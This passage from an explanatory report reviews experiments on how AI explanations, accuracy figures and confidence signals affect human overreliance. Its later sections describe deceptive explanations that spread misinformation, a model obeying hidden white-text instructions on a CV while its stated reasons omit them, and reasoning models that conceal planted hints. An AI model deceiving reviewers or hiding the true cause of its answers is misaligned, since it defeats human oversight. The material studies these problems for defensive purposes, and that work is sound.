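*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows more directly how an explanation affects someone who could catch the error. In the experiment, 257 medical students in China were each given 15 cases and asked to choose the right medication from five options. They divided 100 percentage points among the options, saw advice from GPT-4o (another older OpenAI model), and then divided the points again. They earned more money for putting more points on the correct drug. The AI's advice was right 73.4% of the time, while the students had scored 61.7% on similar questions without it.

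Half of the students received only a recommendation, and the other half also received the medical reasoning behind it. In one case, a 68-year-old man with a past heart attack needed a drug to lower his blood fats. The explanation read much like a note from a competent colleague, going through his test results, comparing them with recommended levels and weighing the two most likely drugs.

When the AI was right, students who saw explanations put an average of 93.7% of their points on the correct drug, compared with 87.4% for students who didn't. When the AI was wrong, students who saw explanations put only 9.4% on the correct drug, compared with 14.3% for the others. Averaged over all cases, explanations improved accuracy by 3.3 percentage points. By the same calculation as before, explanations would lead to better accuracy than a recommendation alone if the AI were right more than about 44%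 of the time.

Accounts of this experiment differ on the size of the effects but all agree on their direction. The figures above, +6.3 and −4.9 points, come from the December 2025 version and from the results table of another draft, Khanna and colleagues' *AI Transparency Paradox*. That draft's text gives +6.0 and −4.4, and its abstract +4.3 and −4.6. The abstract's figures are probably wrong, because they imply an average gain of about 1.9 points, while the draft's introduction repeats them alongside a gain of 3.2.

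The most revealing results in *AI Transparency Paradox* separate the students by their first answer:

| First answer | AI's advice | Points on the correct drug before advice | After a bare recommendation | After an explained recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 85.6% | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 79.9% | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 8.4% | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6.1% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

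The students who started with the right answer and then received wrong advice are the ones an organisation would count on to catch an error. A recommendation without an explanation cut the share of points they gave the correct drug from 79.9% to 35.7%, and adding an explanation cut it by another 14.4 percentage points. Removing the explanation would therefore have left most of the overreliance in place.

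The explanation did almost as much good for students who started with the wrong answer and received right advice, raising the points they put on the correct drug by 13.8. That group matters more for the average because the AI was usually right. An organisation that wants to help weak staff reach an acceptable standard might therefore welcome explanations, but one that wants strong staff to check the AI's output has more reason to worry.

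These results complicate the idea that expertise protects people from misleading explanations. Khanna and colleagues found that when the AI was wrong, explanations lowered the performance of competent but uncertain students by 12.4 points. That is partly because their performance had more room to fall. Students who already had the wrong answer couldn't do much worse, and neither could the physicians who diagnosed 11.5% of skin conditions correctly. To find out whether knowledge protects people, researchers would need to compare groups on cases that both can solve without help.

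Khanna and colleagues also estimated how accurate each student believed the AI to be from how far she moved towards its advice. When the advice was right, students who saw explanations acted as though the AI were 88.2% accurate, about 15 points above the true rate. Students who saw only the recommendations already acted as though it were 83.9% accurate, so explanations added only about four points to the overestimate.

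Some students saw a single recommendation, and others saw the AI's top two choices with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. Khanna and colleagues conclude that the probabilities amplified the harm from explanations. When the advice was wrong, explanations lowered performance by 6.6 points if the AI gave probabilities and by 3.1 points if it gave a single answer. The conclusion is doubtful because the standard errors are 2.4 and 2.1 points, so the difference could easily be chance. Also, among students who read explanations of wrong advice, those who saw probabilities still did slightly better (11.6% of points on the correct drug) than those who saw a single answer (7.3%).

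The researchers propose that systems explain their advice only when their confidence in it is high, or only to less competent users. They estimate that the second policy would be worth $2.59 billion a year in health care, compared with $1.82 billion for explaining every recommendation. These figures come from applying effects found in 257 students to 500 million diagnoses a year, so they are only illustrative. Also, explaining only high-confidence advice works only if the AI's confidence tends to be lower when it is wrong.

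In a smaller trial, *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 111 novice medical students to conditions with and without AI explanations. Misleading explanations significantly reduced the students' diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones gave no significant improvement over having none. With so few students, the trial could have missed a modest benefit. If correct explanations really did not help, adding explanations would lower the students' average accuracy however accurate the AI was.

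### More agreement without better judgement

Results outside medicine are similar, although the errors are harder to define. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) describes a field experiment in which 228 people made 3,002 decisions while screening 48 proposals for new health projects. One group worked alone, a second saw whether GPT-4 (an older model) recommended passing or rejecting each proposal, and a third also saw written reasons for the recommendation. People who saw AI recommendations were 19% more likely to make the recommended decision, especially when it was to reject. Both AI groups made better decisions than the group that worked alone. Adding written reasons made people follow the recommendations more often but did not improve their decisions.

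Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making*, an earlier account of the experiment based on a 2024 working paper, gives a different impression. It describes the version with written reasons as "particularly effective", but its evidence is that screeners were more likely to follow the AI's recommendations because the reasons made those recommendations more credible. It also reports that screeners with AI were nine percentage points more likely to reject a proposal. That might be useful to a sponsor with thousands of applications, but it doesn't show that the screeners rejected the right ones. The later paper raises the concern that written reasons may lead screeners to turn down unconventional proposals with high potential, and these errors would be as hard to discover as a wrongly refused loan.

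*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether toning down persuasive explanations makes people less likely to follow them. The study covered 6,400 decisions on two datasets, one from a census and one about students. Participants saw an AI prediction either alone or with a written explanation that ranged from neutral to extremely persuasive.

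None of the explanations meaningfully improved accuracy over the prediction alone. People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none, both when the prediction was right and when it was wrong. The most persuasive explanations did not increase reliance further, perhaps because participants found them overdone. In exploratory analyses, more persuasive text seemed to make it harder to tell right predictions from wrong ones, but this needs a separate test. Because even a neutral explanation increased reliance in this experiment, toning down the wording is unlikely to solve the problem.

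*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Participants received advice from an AI that drew on more than one type of data. The advice was either a single combined recommendation or broken down by data type, and came with or without a plain-language explanation. Explanations raised the share of right advice that people accepted from 69.9% to 74.6%, but made no statistically significant difference to the share of wrong advice they overrode (40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with them). Overall, explanations improved appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 points, depending on how the AI presented its advice.

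That is a real benefit, because people used good advice less when it came without an explanation. But the experiment doesn't rule out that explanations made people worse at catching errors. The confidence interval runs from a fall of about nine percentage points in the share of wrong advice that people overrode to a rise of about four. The paper warns against reading the result as evidence that explanations help people tell correct advice from incorrect.

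Three of these experiments allow a direct comparison of recommendations with and without an explanation. The table shows how many percentage points the explanation added or removed.

| Experiment | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | AI accuracy at which the average breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, lay people | +4.8 | −6.5 | 58% |
| Khanna and colleagues | +6.3 | −4.9 | 44% |
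| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | +4.7 | −2.3 (not significant) | 33% (very uncertain) |

The three experiments used different measures, so their exact numbers aren't comparable. But in all three, explanations seem to have made people more willing to follow the AI in general, much as if a manager had told them to trust the system more. Explanations that helped people tell right outputs from wrong ones would have led them to accept more of the right ones and fewer of the wrong ones.

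### Favourable results from dermatologists

The best evidence for explanations comes from specialists who received them in their own professional terms. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) trained a system on skin images in which dermatologists had marked the features that distinguish melanomas from moles. For each image, the system gave a diagnosis, named a feature that supported it and highlighted where that feature appeared.

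In the experiment, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images each, first with the AI's diagnosis alone and later with explanations as well. Their balanced accuracy, which is the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on moles, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. The improvement was statistically significant and unrelated to the dermatologists' years of experience. But only 34 of them improved, while 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

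All the dermatologists saw the same images twice, always with the explanations the second time, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the images again. Chanda and colleagues consider this unlikely because earlier research found that physicians are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before, but that research concerned radiology. A second group that saw the explanations first would have shown whether the order mattered.

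The improvement also doesn't show that the dermatologists caught more of the AI's errors. In the 753 cases the researchers analysed with eye tracking, dermatologists disagreed with the AI 109 times when they saw only its diagnosis and 95 times when they also saw explanations. The AI was right in most cases, so agreeing with it more often would raise accuracy even if they were no better at spotting its mistakes.

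Judging by their eye movements, the dermatologists who saw explanations were evidently still examining the cases in which something seemed wrong, rather than reading passively. With explanations, their eyes stopped at about 23 points on the screen when they disagreed with the AI and about 17 when they agreed, compared with about 20 and 14 without explanations. The higher counts with explanations may partly reflect that there was more on the screen to look at.

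The content of the explanations may also matter. In an earlier experiment, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), the system displayed every feature it had detected, including those with low confidence. The explanations significantly increased the dermatologists' trust in the system and their confidence in their own diagnoses, but not their diagnostic accuracy. In the later experiment, the researchers displayed only the feature with the highest confidence, which they think made the explanations easier to use and more likely to be correct. They had also improved the system's accuracy and given participants fewer tasks, so they cannot say which change explains the different result.

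## When can an explanation expose an error, and when can it not?

Explanations usually make people more willing to follow an AI system, but in a few experiments they have helped people catch its errors. One proposed reason for the difference is that explanations vary in what they let readers check. Another is that checking is not always worth the effort.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only if it makes the answer easier to verify. Most explanations describe how the system arrived at its answer. Suppose a system classifies a film review as positive and highlights a sentence praising the special effects. The highlight may accurately show what influenced the system, but the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible, so a reader has to read the whole review to check the answer. If the question is where Einstein was born, a reader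 can verify the answer from a highlighted sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia.

To support the argument, they checked whether people with AI and explanations did better than either the people or the AI alone in 29 decision tasks from earlier studies. They judged that the explanations allowed verification in only five tasks, and the combination did better in all five. Of the other 24 tasks, the combination did no better in 21 and appeared to do better in three, but in those three people also did well with just the AI's answer and confidence score.

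The split is very neat, but it would be more convincing if Fok and Weld had predicted it instead of sorting studies whose results were already published. Their standard is also demanding, since an explanation can help people catch more errors without helping those people perform better than the AI.

How much an explanation helps someone check an answer depends on the question. If a system recommends one of three suppliers as the cheapest and shows only that supplier's prices, a buyer can't tell whether the recommendation is right without also seeing the other two suppliers' prices.

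### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, start from the reader's effort. A person can do the task herself, verify the AI's answer or simply accept it, and she weighs what each option costs against what she gains. In simplified form, she checks when

*q* × *B* > *C*

where *q* is the chance that the output is wrong, *B* is the benefit of correcting a wrong output and *C* is the effort of checking. An explanation reduces overreliance if it makes *C* much smaller. If reading the explanation takes as long as doing the task, it changes nothing.

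Across five studies, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions it also marked a route to that exit. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the marked route went through a wall.

| What the researchers varied | New participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the maze, and whether people saw a marked route | 340 | The route reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, but not in small or medium ones |
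| Marked route or written directions ("left, up, right…") | 170 | People overrelied more with written directions |
| How obvious the error was | 31 | Nobody overrelied when the route turned blue after crossing a wall |
| A bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per correct maze | 114 | People overrelied less for 50 cents |
| How much pay people would give up to get an explanation | 76 | They gave up more in medium mazes than in small ones, and more for marked routes than for written directions |

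The written directions contained the same information as the marked route, but people had to trace them through the maze step by step. In an exploratory analysis, the directions were no better than no explanation.

The result for the blue route is the most striking but the least certain, because only 15 people saw that route, each with three wrong suggestions. Even if those 45 decisions were independent, a true overreliance rate of 3% would produce no mistakes about a quarter of the time.

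The bonus study illustrates the formula. With one suggestion in five wrong, a person who found and corrected every error would gain an average of 10 cents per maze from the larger bonus (0.2 × 50 cents) and 0.2 cents from the smaller one. The formula also helps explain why people stop checking reliable systems. If one output in 500 is wrong, correcting an error must be worth $50 for the average check to be worth 10 cents.

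Vasconcelos and colleagues also expected the marked route to help in medium mazes, and expected its effect in the largest mazes to depend on how inclined a person is towards demanding mental work. The results supported neither prediction. The larger limitation is that every wrong suggestion came with a visibly impossible route. The researchers chose such explanations to keep explanation quality from affecting the results, but real systems often give reasons for wrong answers that contain no visible flaw. The experiments therefore show that people will use a good check if it takes little effort, but not that AI systems usually provide one.

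### A marked route and a credit score

The marked route in a large maze meets both conditions. Because the route is complete, anyone who follows it can tell whether it reaches the exit, and following it takes far less effort than solving the maze.

Suppose a lender's system gives an applicant a low score and lists the variables that lowered it most, such as a high ratio of debt to income and a short credit history. The loan officer cannot verify the score from this list. Both items may be true, and both are sensible grounds for caution even if this applicant would repay. Fok and Weld point out that one borrower may repay while another with an identical record defaults, so no list drawn from those records could show whether the applicant will repay. The list also saves the officer little work, because she would still have to assess the whole application to judge whether the score was reasonable.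 A study of lending decisions with explanations of this kind is among the 21 failures in their comparison.

Such a list can still reveal a false input. If it includes a missed payment that the applicant actually made, he can prove the error with a bank statement. This gives him a reason to demand a new decision, though the lender might have refused him anyway. Fok and Weld allow for similar cases in medicine. If a system diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to doubt the diagnosis. They think such cases are rare, because systems often make bad decisions for credible reasons. A system may also give a bad reason for a right answer, so a reader who rejects every badly explained output will reject some correct ones.

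### Measuring verifiability

A 2026 measure makes it possible to compare explanations directly. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, define error verifiability as how well a reader can tell right answers from wrong ones given the model's justification. They sort answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether a reader who saw only the answer judged it correctly. Then they measure how often a reader who also sees the justification judges correctly in each group, and take the plain average:

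error verifiability = ¼ (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + *v*₃ + *v*₄)

These are the figures for DeepSeek-V3, an older model, on school arithmetic problems:

| Answer | Verdict without the justification | Correct verdicts with the justification |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accepted it (mistaken) | *v*₁ = 7.3% |
| Wrong | Rejected it (correct) | *v*₂ = 26.3% |
| Right | Rejected it (mistaken) | *v*₃ = 95.0% |
| Right | Accepted it (correct) | *v*₄ = 99.1% |

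The average is 56.9%. A reader who accepted every answer would score 50%, so these justifications were barely useful for finding errors, although the model answered 95.9% of the questions correctly. The average gives correct and incorrect answers equal weight, so the model's high accuracy doesn't hide this.

In the second row, the justifications seem to have led readers to accept wrong answers they would otherwise have rejected, but some of the drop in correct rejections may come from the test's design. The "readers" were three small LLMs that could reason before judging a bare answer but not before judging one with a justification. The sample was also small, since 200 questions at this accuracy leave only about eight wrong answers.

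Zhu and colleagues report that more accurate models tend to have lower error verifiability. This may be partly because strong models fail mainly on hard questions, where anyone would struggle to find the mistake. Llama 4 Maverick was one exception on competition mathematics, where it was right 90.3% of the time and had the highest verifiability (0.833) of the seven models tested.

They also rewrote the justifications of three small models, keeping the answers the same, to see what would help readers. Numbered steps, a more professional style and simpler language all lowered verifiability on the arithmetic problems and had small, mixed effects on harder mathematics. Expressing doubt where the model's confidence was low barely helped.

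Two changes did help, and both added information. For mathematics, a model compared the justification with other attempts at the same question and rewrote it to point out the discrepancies, which raised the score by 0.024 to 0.083. This didn't work consistently for factual questions. For those, a stronger model checked each claim separately, and the rewritten text had a note beside each one that was false or that the model couldn't confirm. This raised the score by 0.026 to 0.086. An organisation with access to such a checker might do better to use it on the answers before anyone sees them.

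The evidence from people is limited. In one test, nineteen undergraduates judged answers to competition-level mathematics problems. They were right 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% with them. Their verdicts agreed only moderately with those of the LLM readers.

### Sources, evidence and contradictions

If new information helps people spot errors, links to sources should be useful. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested this with 308 people who answered difficult factual questions with help from an invented LLM called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it came with clickable sources. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers, though less than explanations did, and reduced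 reliance on wrong ones.

It is less clear that people benefited by reading the sources. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, note that Kim's participants clicked on any source only 22% to 28% of the time, and that the researchers had vetted the sources for quality. They suspect that the sources' credibility mattered more than their contents. If so, a chatbot could mislead people who never click by citing a respectable website for a claim the website doesn't support.

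Kim and colleagues also found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. One question in their preliminary study was whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo. If an explanation counted three Games for Paris and two for Tokyo but concluded that Tokyo had hosted more, a reader could easily reject it without knowing anything about the Olympics. People relied less on wrong answers with contradictory explanations than on wrong answers with no explanation. However, only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and the researchers didn't insert these deliberately, so the questions involved may have differed in other ways.

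Warren and colleagues made the evidence easier to reach by putting two documents on the same screen with the claim, each one click away. They showed 208 people eight claims that professional fact-checkers had examined, each with an AI verdict of true or false. Half the verdicts were wrong. People had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

This time, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. Participants said they had used the evidence in 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other source of information. They accepted 73.4% of the system's correct verdicts and 35.7% of its wrong ones. The type of explanation made no significant difference to either figure, whether it gave reasons for the verdict or for the system's uncertainty, or only restated the verdict.

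An overreliance rate of 35.7% is low compared with most of the experiments described so far, but the design doesn't show that the evidence was responsible, because there was no comparison group without access to it. Rejecting a verdict was also easy, because choosing "do more research" didn't commit people to doing any. They also chose it for more than a quarter of the correct verdicts, and in an office each of those choices would create extra work for somebody.

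The study suggests that explanations can take the place of evidence. In the group without real explanations, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups that had them. Opening fewer documents did no measurable harm here, perhaps because the explanations quoted or summarised the documents and people could compare the two. Some participants said they had spotted errors in the AI's logic that way. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some people treated statistics as a sign of reliability, which a forger could easily exploit.

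### Reasons in words and puzzles in pictures

The best result for explanations written by a model comes from an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 science and engineering students ten logical reasoning questions each, with answers from ChatGPT-5. The researchers chose the questions so that six of the AI's answers were right and four were wrong. In the table, "recovery" means that a student rejected a wrong answer and found the right one.

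| What students saw | Agreed with right answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer with an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer with the model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

A fourth group saw the model's probabilities for each option and was about as accurate as the group that saw only the answer.

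Students who read the model's reasons accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, as they should if an explanation is useful. They were also more accurate than the AI, which was right 60% of the time. The explanations probably helped because an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so students could compare each step of the argument with the text. Students were also paid ten shekels for each correct answer, which gave them a reason to make the effort.

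This result should be replicated before anyone bases a safeguard on it. Each group had only 20 students, so the recovery rates of 47.5% and 27.5% amount to 38 and 22 successes out of 80. Cohen and colleagues report pairwise tests confirming that the model's explanations raised overall accuracy, but none for recovery. Their overall test for recovery has exactly the same values as the one for accuracy, which may be a copying error. Even at the higher recovery rate, students failed to correct more than half of the wrong answers.

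The finding also complicates Fok and Weld's theory. The expert explanations here came from an earlier LSAT experiment, and Fok and Weld had judged that the explanations in that experiment did not let people verify the answer. Perhaps the new model's reasoning was easier to follow. If so, whether people can verify an answer depends on the particular explanation as well as the kind of task.

In the paper's other task, explanations didn't help. Students had to complete a grid of shapes by working out the pattern, as in some intelligence tests. In one study, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer and finally saw an explanation. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after seeing the explanation. Their confidence at the same three stages, on a five-point scale, was 3.66, 3.61 and 3.81, so the explanation made them more confident but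 not more accurate.

In a second study with 100 students, those who read explanations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, recovered from 16.2% of its wrong answers. That was the lowest rate of any group with AI help, though the differences between those groups were not statistically significant. Cohen and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to translate a verbal explanation back into shapes and positions. The written maze directions may have failed for the same reason. But a much newer model explained the law questions, so better explanations could also account for the difference between the tasks.

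### Right answers with wrong reasons

Checking whether an answer is right does not protect people from a bad explanation of it. In *Don't be fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) studied 160 people who worked with an AI whose correct advice sometimes came with incorrect explanations. The incorrect explanations made people perform worse while they had the AI's help, and left them with faulty methods that hurt their performance when they later worked without it.

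This matters most for new staff. Suppose a trainee at an insurer sees several correct refusals, each justified by the wrong clause of the policy. Her supervisor finds no errors in her decisions, because the refusals are right. Months later she applies the wrong clause to a claim that the insurer should have paid.

Some explanations are meant to deceive. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested such explanations on 1,192 people in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems and can amplify belief in misinformation*. Participants judged true and false news headlines with the help of AI classifications, some deliberately wrong. A wrong classification increased belief in false headlines more when it came with a deceptive explanation than when it came alone. Deceptive explanations were also more persuasive than honest ones. A habit of reflective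 thinking did not reliably protect people.

People found deceptive explanations less credible when the reasons didn't logically support the conclusion, which is consistent with Kim's finding on contradictions. But checking the logic is a limited defence, because a fraudster can write a valid argument from false premises. A reader can catch that only by checking the premises against something the fraudster doesn't control.

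### Explanations that leave out the real cause

An explanation can also be true, sensible and easy to check, yet omit what produced the answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reports the real cause. Fok and Weld argue that faithfulness matters less than verifiability for a single decision, because someone who can confirm that an answer is right doesn't need to know how the system found it.

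Checking the reasons given in an explanation can expose ordinary errors but not tampering. If a model follows an instruction hidden in white text on a CV, its explanation might attribute the applicant's high score to ten years of experience. The recruiter can confirm the ten years and still not know that the hidden text determined the score.

Researchers can measure such omissions by planting the cause. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint to a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, and the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now old, and planted hints in test questions are not the same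 as tampering in an office. But the result shows that a model can write long reasoning that omits the fact a reviewer most needs.

Newer evidence is somewhat more encouraging. *A positive case for faithfulness* (Mayne and colleagues, 2026), cited by Zhu and colleagues, found that models' explanations of their own answers help to predict the models' behaviour, and that leading models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. According to Zhu and colleagues, this self-knowledge doesn't lead to explanations that let readers verify the answer. It could help an auditor who studies how a system behaves across many cases, but the recruiter with one suspicious CV would still need to see the full text that the model received.

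## Which warnings, displays and working routines help?

An organisation can also publish the system's accuracy, mark doubtful cases, keep a disclaimer on the screen, or make staff decide before they see the AI's answer. Measures that point to particular doubtful outputs look the most promising. General warnings and delays mostly change how often people follow the AI, regardless of whether it is right.

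### More suspicion or better judgement

Suppose a bank tells its staff to be more sceptical of a fraud-detection system, and they then catch twice as many of its errors. They may have become better at spotting errors, or they may be rejecting more of the system's decisions, whether correct or not.

Signal detection theory separates a reviewer's readiness to reject outputs from her ability to tell right ones from wrong ones. She rejects an output when her doubt about it passes a threshold. Wrong outputs cause more doubt on average, but some right ones look odd and some wrong ones look fine. A stern warning can lower her threshold, so that she rejects more of both. To reject more wrong outputs without rejecting more right ones, she needs something that makes the two easier to tell apart.

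The table describes a hypothetical reviewer who checks the yes-or-no decisions of an AI that is right 90% of the time, assuming her doubts follow a normal distribution.

| Reviewer | Right outputs rejected | Wrong outputs rejected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6.7% | 30.9% | 87.1% |
| More suspicious | 30.9% | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| Better at telling right from wrong | 6.7% | 69.1% | 90.9% |

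Suspicion more than doubles the share of AI errors a reviewer catches, but lowers her accuracy by 18 points. With better judgement, she catches as many errors without wrongly reversing more correct decisions, and only in this case does better than the AI alone. Suspicion could still be worthwhile where missed errors do far more harm than mistaken reversals.

### Accuracy figures and standing disclaimers

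Telling people how accurate a system is can protect them from a bad one. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024), participants read transcripts of a 1950s American game show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person. They earned money for identifying the honest one. They guessed for five transcripts, then saw an AI's guess for each and could switch to it.

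The guesses came from GPT-4, an older model. The researchers chose transcripts to create advisers that were right 20%, 40% or 60% of the time. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time. Only some participants learned their adviser's accuracy.

| Adviser's accuracy | Accuracy hidden | Accuracy disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | People did significantly worse than on their own | Disclosure prevented the drop |
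| 40% | Slightly worse, but not significantly | No improvement over their own guesses |
| 60% | Significantly better than on their own | Significantly better, with similar reliance |

Bhattacharya and colleagues attribute the harm from the worst adviser to participants' assumption that the AI was better at detecting lies than it was. Disclosure corrected that assumption but changed little for the best adviser, whose accuracy roughly matched what people expected.

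Staff usually need to catch the occasional errors that a fairly good system makes, and an overall accuracy figure doesn't show them where those errors are. In a study of 272 people described in *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026), stating a system's overall accuracy did not improve decisions.

An accuracy figure can also mislead. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers told people different accuracy rates for an AI whose real accuracy stayed the same. People followed the AI more when they heard a high rate and less when they heard a low one. A supplier's high test score could therefore increase overreliance on a system that is less accurate in the buyer's office.

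A standing disclaimer, such as "AI can make mistakes", contains even less information. It takes almost no time to read, but it is the same on right and wrong outputs, so it cannot help anyone tell them apart. If it has any effect, it probably changes how suspicious the reader is of all outputs. Even a direct instruction may not do that. Fysh and Bindemann, whose work Kokje and colleagues review, found that an AI's judgements influenced people who had been told to ignore them. A disclaimer may still help a new user who doesn't know that a chatbot invents facts, but an organisation shouldn't rely on one to catch errors.

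### Confidence signals for individual cases

A signal that varies from case to case could help more, because it can direct attention to the outputs most likely to be wrong. The system's own confidence is an obvious candidate, but results are discouraging in face matching, where people decide whether two photographs show the same person, as a border guard does with a passport. In three earlier studies that Kokje and colleagues review, people saw a similarity score, and in two of these they also saw the AI's verdict of "match" or "mismatch". The score did not reduce overreliance in any of the three. One study found a marginal improvement in performance, but only when the AI was right.

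One likely reason is that the score and the verdict come from the same calculation. If the algorithm mistakes two brothers for one man, it will probably also give their photographs a high similarity score.

The AI's past performance on similar cases is a more independent guide. In the study Wang describes, this information improved people's decisions, especially when the AI was confident but wrong. However, people did not report understanding the system any better.

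Suppose a lender's system is right 95% of the time overall but was right on only 12 of the last 20 applications from seasonal workers. A loan officer who knows this has a good reason to check the next seasonal worker's application more carefully. But 20 applications is a small sample, and the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 78%. The figure also leaves out most refused applicants, because nobody learns whether they would have repaid. Someone also has to decide which cases count as similar. If the system fails on applicants with two employers but the display groups applicants by age, the officer won't see the weakness.

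### A traffic light for physicians

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant recent test of a confidence signal, a randomised trial with 72 physicians. A behavioural nudge steers people by changing how a choice is presented, without restricting what they can do. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, an older OpenAI model. The researchers had planted a clinically significant error in three of the six recommendations.

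Both groups could see the recommendations, but only the treatment group saw the nudge. It showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a rating of the specific recommendation, given as a number and a coloured light.

The registry entry that Lahore University of Management Sciences filed before the trial gives the planned design in more detail. The physicians had to hold a medical registration in Pakistan and have at least ten hours of training in using an LLM, including practice in evaluating its output. They would see the cases in random order during a supervised session of about 75 minutes. For the coloured light, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro Thinking and GPT-5.1) would each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the average would determine the colour:

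| Colour | Average confidence of the three models |
|---|---|
| Red | Below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests |
| Orange | Above that accuracy but below 100% |
| Green | 100% |

Reviewers scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. They assessed the possible diagnoses considered, the findings for and against them, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps. Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on average (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The nudge probably helped, but the benefit could be very small or quite large.

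The trial's abstract reports only this difference and gives no separate result for the three correct recommendations, so it is unclear whether the physicians became better at telling right advice from wrong. If the score is an average over all six cases, the result could come from a gain of 15.2 points on the faulty recommendations and no change on the correct ones, or from a gain of 20 points on the faulty ones and a loss of 4.8 on the correct ones. That loss would matter much more in a hospital, where most recommendations are right. With a loss that size and a 20-point gain, the nudge would lower the average score if fewer than about 19% of recommendations were wrong.

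The score also measures the quality of a physician's reasoning, which is related to overreliance but different from it. A physician could reject a wrong diagnosis and still lose points for proposing the wrong next test.

The trial also cannot show which part of the nudge worked, because the treatment group saw both the coloured light and the general accuracy figure, and the control group saw neither. The result in *Beyond Confidence Scores* suggests that the light mattered more than the figure. A third group that saw only the figure would have tested this and shown whether the light does more than remind physicians to be careful.

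### When the signal is confidently wrong

The traffic light depends on other models detecting the error, and this was probably easier in the trial than it would be in practice, because the researchers inserted the errors deliberately. A model that can solve a case will often detect a wrong answer inserted into the recommendation. But a model's own mistakes usually occur in cases that are difficult for it, and these may be difficult for other models for the same reasons. GPT-5.1 was also to rate recommendations that ChatGPT-5.1 had produced, so one of the three rating models was closely related to the model that produced the recommendations.

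Averaging can also hide useful disagreement between the models. Suppose ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests is 80%, and the three models' confidence ratings for a recommendation are 95%, 90% and 60%. The average is 81.7%, so the light is orange, even though one model's rating is much lower than the others. If all three models make the same mistake, the light may well be green.

The trial's abstract does not give the physicians' results by colour, but an invented example shows the danger. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong, and a signal flags 80 of the wrong outputs and 90 of the correct ones. A flagged output has a 47% chance of being wrong (80 out of 170), and an unflagged one has a 2.4% chance (20 out of 830). The signal is informative, so an employee with little time should start with the flagged outputs.

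Whether the signal helps her catch more errors depends on how she handles the outputs it doesn't flag. Suppose she caught half of the 100 errors without the signal, which flags 80 of them. If she now catches 60% of the flagged errors and 10% of the unflagged ones, she catches 48 + 2 = 50, the same as before. The signal has saved her time, but more of the errors she misses are now in unflagged outputs, where nobody expects them. If it flagged only 60 of the errors, she would catch 36 + 4 = 40, fewer than without the signal.

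A fraudster can also try different inputs until the signal turns green. An organisation can limit the damage by having staff check a random sample of unflagged outputs as carefully as the flagged ones. The sample also shows how many errors the signal misses, which is otherwise hard to measure.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

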